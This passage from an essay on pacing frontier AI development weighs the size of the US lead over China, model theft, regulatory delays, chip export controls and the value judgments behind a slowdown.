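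In the first two rows, China would appear to be catching up while the true US lead stayed the same or grew. American labs would lose some sales as customers saw the public lead shrink. ChinaTalk argues that this revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies. But with a public lead of only a month, a cheap Chinese model would be a tempting substitute.

Delaying releases also doesn't address Amodei's first concern, because capabilities would grow as fast as before inside the companies. For the same reason, ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing. A delay would give testers time to find ways the public could misuse a model, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was evaluating its agents.

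### Theft and mistaken measurements

Both cases assume that American labs can keep secret whatever they hold back. Spies could steal research secrets or a model's parameters, and ideas also spread through gossip, including at San Francisco house parties, as ChinaTalk notes. If a Chinese lab obtained the parameters of an unreleased model, it would immediately match the leader's capability, however long the measured lead had been. Longer delays would make such a theft more valuable, because the stolen model would be further ahead of any public model. Holding models back therefore requires much better security than releasing them quickly.

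The lead might also be shorter than it looks. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* notes that the two governments and their companies have no reason to disclose their progress, so outsiders learn the true position only when an event such as the release of DeepSeek's R1 reveals it. If the lead is four months, halving American compute would cut it to one. It is just as possible that the lead is longer than it looks, because of unreleased American models. But underestimating it wastes time that could have gone into safety, while overestimating it could lose the lead altogether. Anyone who accepts Amodei's second premise should therefore plan with a number near the low end of the estimates.

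Slowing down would make the American lead harder to measure, since outside testers mostly see released models. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have access to unreleased American models. They could tell a government how large the lead was without publishing anything a competitor could use, although they couldn't test unreleased Chinese models.

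### A short lead and heavy regulation

David Sacks has warned that the US could lose its lead of six to nine months through overregulation. Amodei considers the stakes at least as high. Both treat the lead as a limited amount of time, but they disagree about what is worth using it for.

Sacks' conclusion follows for a long pause that only Americans observe, but not for every rule. The *ModelTalk* panel discussed an 18-month pause, which is at least twice the lead that Sacks estimates. Astral Codex Ten goes through the concrete demands of safety advocates and guesses that together they would affect the race by 1 or 2%. If that means 2% of American compute, the formula implies that the US lead would shrink by less than three days.

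That guess may be too low, because the delay from a rule often comes from waiting for a decision. If labs needed a regulator's approval before each major training run and approval took three months, they would lose close to three months per run, nearly half the lead, unless they could use the time for other work. If they needed approval only for a release, they could work on the next model while they waited, and the table above would apply. Someone who shares Sacks' worry therefore has good reason to oppose required approval for training runs, but much less reason to oppose it for releases.

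Chinese companies also face reviews before they release models. By the end of 2025, more than 700 generative AI models had completed the government's filing process, according to an article on the legal website Lawfare. Much of that process concerns political content, so it is a poor template for safety testing, but China's labs have stayed within months of the frontier while complying with it.

### Electricity, data, deployment and open models

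Many people in Washington worry that China could win in some other way even if its models remain behind. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, calls these worries the "but China" bundle. She sorts them into worries about inputs that might let China speed up and worries about uses in which it might already be ahead.

Talent is one such input. China trains many scientists and engineers, and well-known researchers have returned from America to run AI work at Moonshot and Tencent. Qian replies that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

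Qian gives China's abundant electricity little weight because a slowdown wouldn't turn it into the chips China lacks. This is convincing for a slowdown of a year or two, but less so for one of five years. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek expects the chip shortage to have eased by then, which would make cheap power more useful.

State surveillance and a huge online population also give Chinese labs less of a data advantage than is supposed. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and that platforms such as WeChat keep outside crawlers away, so Chinese and US labs pre-train largely on the same Western internet. Later training needs specialised tasks and examples, and the Chinese industry that produces them is at a very early stage.

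Deployment is a stronger worry, because a country could gain more from good models in every factory than from the best model in a few laboratories. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) puts the United States ahead in software and AI agents and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots. Qian's general reply is that people mistake the targets in Chinese policy documents for achievements, and a few striking examples for the whole country. She also thinks that many of these strengths have little to do with progress at the frontier. Her second point doesn't answer the economic worry, but it weakens the case against pacing, because American companies could keep installing existing models in factories and offices while the development of new ones slowed down.

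Webster goes further and questions whether there is a single lead. He defines a lead as a set of tasks that a given user can do with one country's models but not with the other's. By that definition, the United States leads on tasks that need the strongest model, while China leads wherever a user needs a fairly strong model and wants to run it on their own computers without the developer's permission. A bank that can't send its data abroad and a team working on a hard mathematical problem would therefore disagree about who is ahead.

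His definition makes Amodei's second premise more precise, because only some tasks are dangerous in a rival's hands. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the step from a better model to military domination "incomplete", since drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as software. He would ask whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and how long it will last. Cyberattacks come closest to meeting his conditions, because they need little besides a capable model and computers to run it. British and American government testers have measured a gap in cyber capability.

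### Whether any lead would feel sufficient

When Qian visited Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would make America more comfortable with pacing by putting it further ahead. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Amodei's goal of a lead "as large as possible" doesn't specify how large is enough either.

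This describes the public debate well, but a sufficient lead can be defined. It is the delay that safety work needs, plus a margin for measurement error, minus the time the follower loses when the leader slows down. If safety work needs 12 months, the margin is three months and the follower loses four, a sufficient lead is 11 months. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that in November Amodei answered the China objection by saying that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But nobody who wants a longer lead first has publicly committed to the size of lead at which they would support slowing down, and until someone does, Qian's suspicion is reasonable.

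Companies have used the Chinese threat to argue against regulation before. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned the same year, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that both an AI race and talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. They suggested describing AI development in ways that favour cooperation.

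A longer lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage American projects before the advantage became permanent. Chinese leaders could see the time that Amodei wants for safety as their last chance to act. How likely this is depends on what they believe about AI, and there is little public evidence of that.

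The first reactions to Amodei's essay were hostile in both the US and China. Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). A commentary in the party newspaper Global Times, quoted in TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*, argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of the technology. Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a small step toward the coordination that Amodei's plan requires.

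### Selling chips or withholding them

If the lead determines how far America can slow down, every advanced chip sold to China leaves less time to do so. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. At Davos, he had compared chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea on the grounds that Boeing would profit. He now supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chips and chipmaking.

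People in the Chinese industry have said that the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a Tencent cloud executive, who in May 2025 called the chip shortage the most severe problem. It also reports Liang saying that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results. In the formula, a penalty of that size corresponds to three to six months. But Liang was comparing the H800 with the H100, and DeepSeek's engineers later worked around much of the H800's handicap.

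The best argument for keeping China dependent through sales, as Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick propose, concerns effects beyond the next few years. Every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company buys is one it doesn't buy from Huawei. Huawei's sales pay for better chips, and its customers help improve its software. The company is already looking for business abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Huawei has offered to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that Washington hurried to prepare a rival offer. China would also have more to lose from a later ban if it relied on Nvidia.

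But the harms of this strategy come before the benefits. About 1.1 million H200s would have been enough to cut the US lead by six months at the end of 2025, and they would have kept working for years after any ban. Dependence takes much longer to develop and requires a willing buyer.

Lawfare takes Beijing's refusal of the H200 as the clearest sign that China is not sprinting towards human-level AI, because a country that wanted the best models above all else would have taken the better chip. If so, the third premise of Amodei's argument is weaker than it looks. The refusal could also mean that Beijing is willing to fall behind for a few years to be independent later. In either case, Beijing has shown that it will accept slower progress in its own labs for another goal, so it might accept some for safety too, though it would be rash to count on that.

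China can retaliate against controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for precision-guided missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that the American AI boom also relies on Chinese data centre components. Retaliation could therefore slow American labs directly. Washington nevertheless restricted remote access in November, as Amodei had asked. Trump and Amodei both want the longest possible lead, but only Amodei wants to use part of it to slow down.

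### Facts and values

Evidence could settle several of these disputes: how much Chinese labs slow down when they have less to copy, how many months of delay a particular rule would cause, whether Beijing would match American restraint, and what safety researchers could do with the extra time. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the lead leaves room for precautions, but doubts his view that careful engineering can make the risks very small. If Mowshowitz is right, a delay of a few months would achieve much less than Amodei hopes.

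Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8% but raised the chance of a lasting Chinese lead from 5% to 15%. The slowdown would be worthwhile only to someone who thinks the catastrophe is more than five times as bad as the Chinese lead. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone would accept that trade, while someone who mainly fears worldwide dictatorship might refuse it.

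People also disagree about the value of time. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei still wants to slow down. Others would put more weight on the patients who would die during the delay. People outside the US and China may care less about which country leads than about having any influence over the result. Kumari (2026) raises this concern from India in *AI slow down*.
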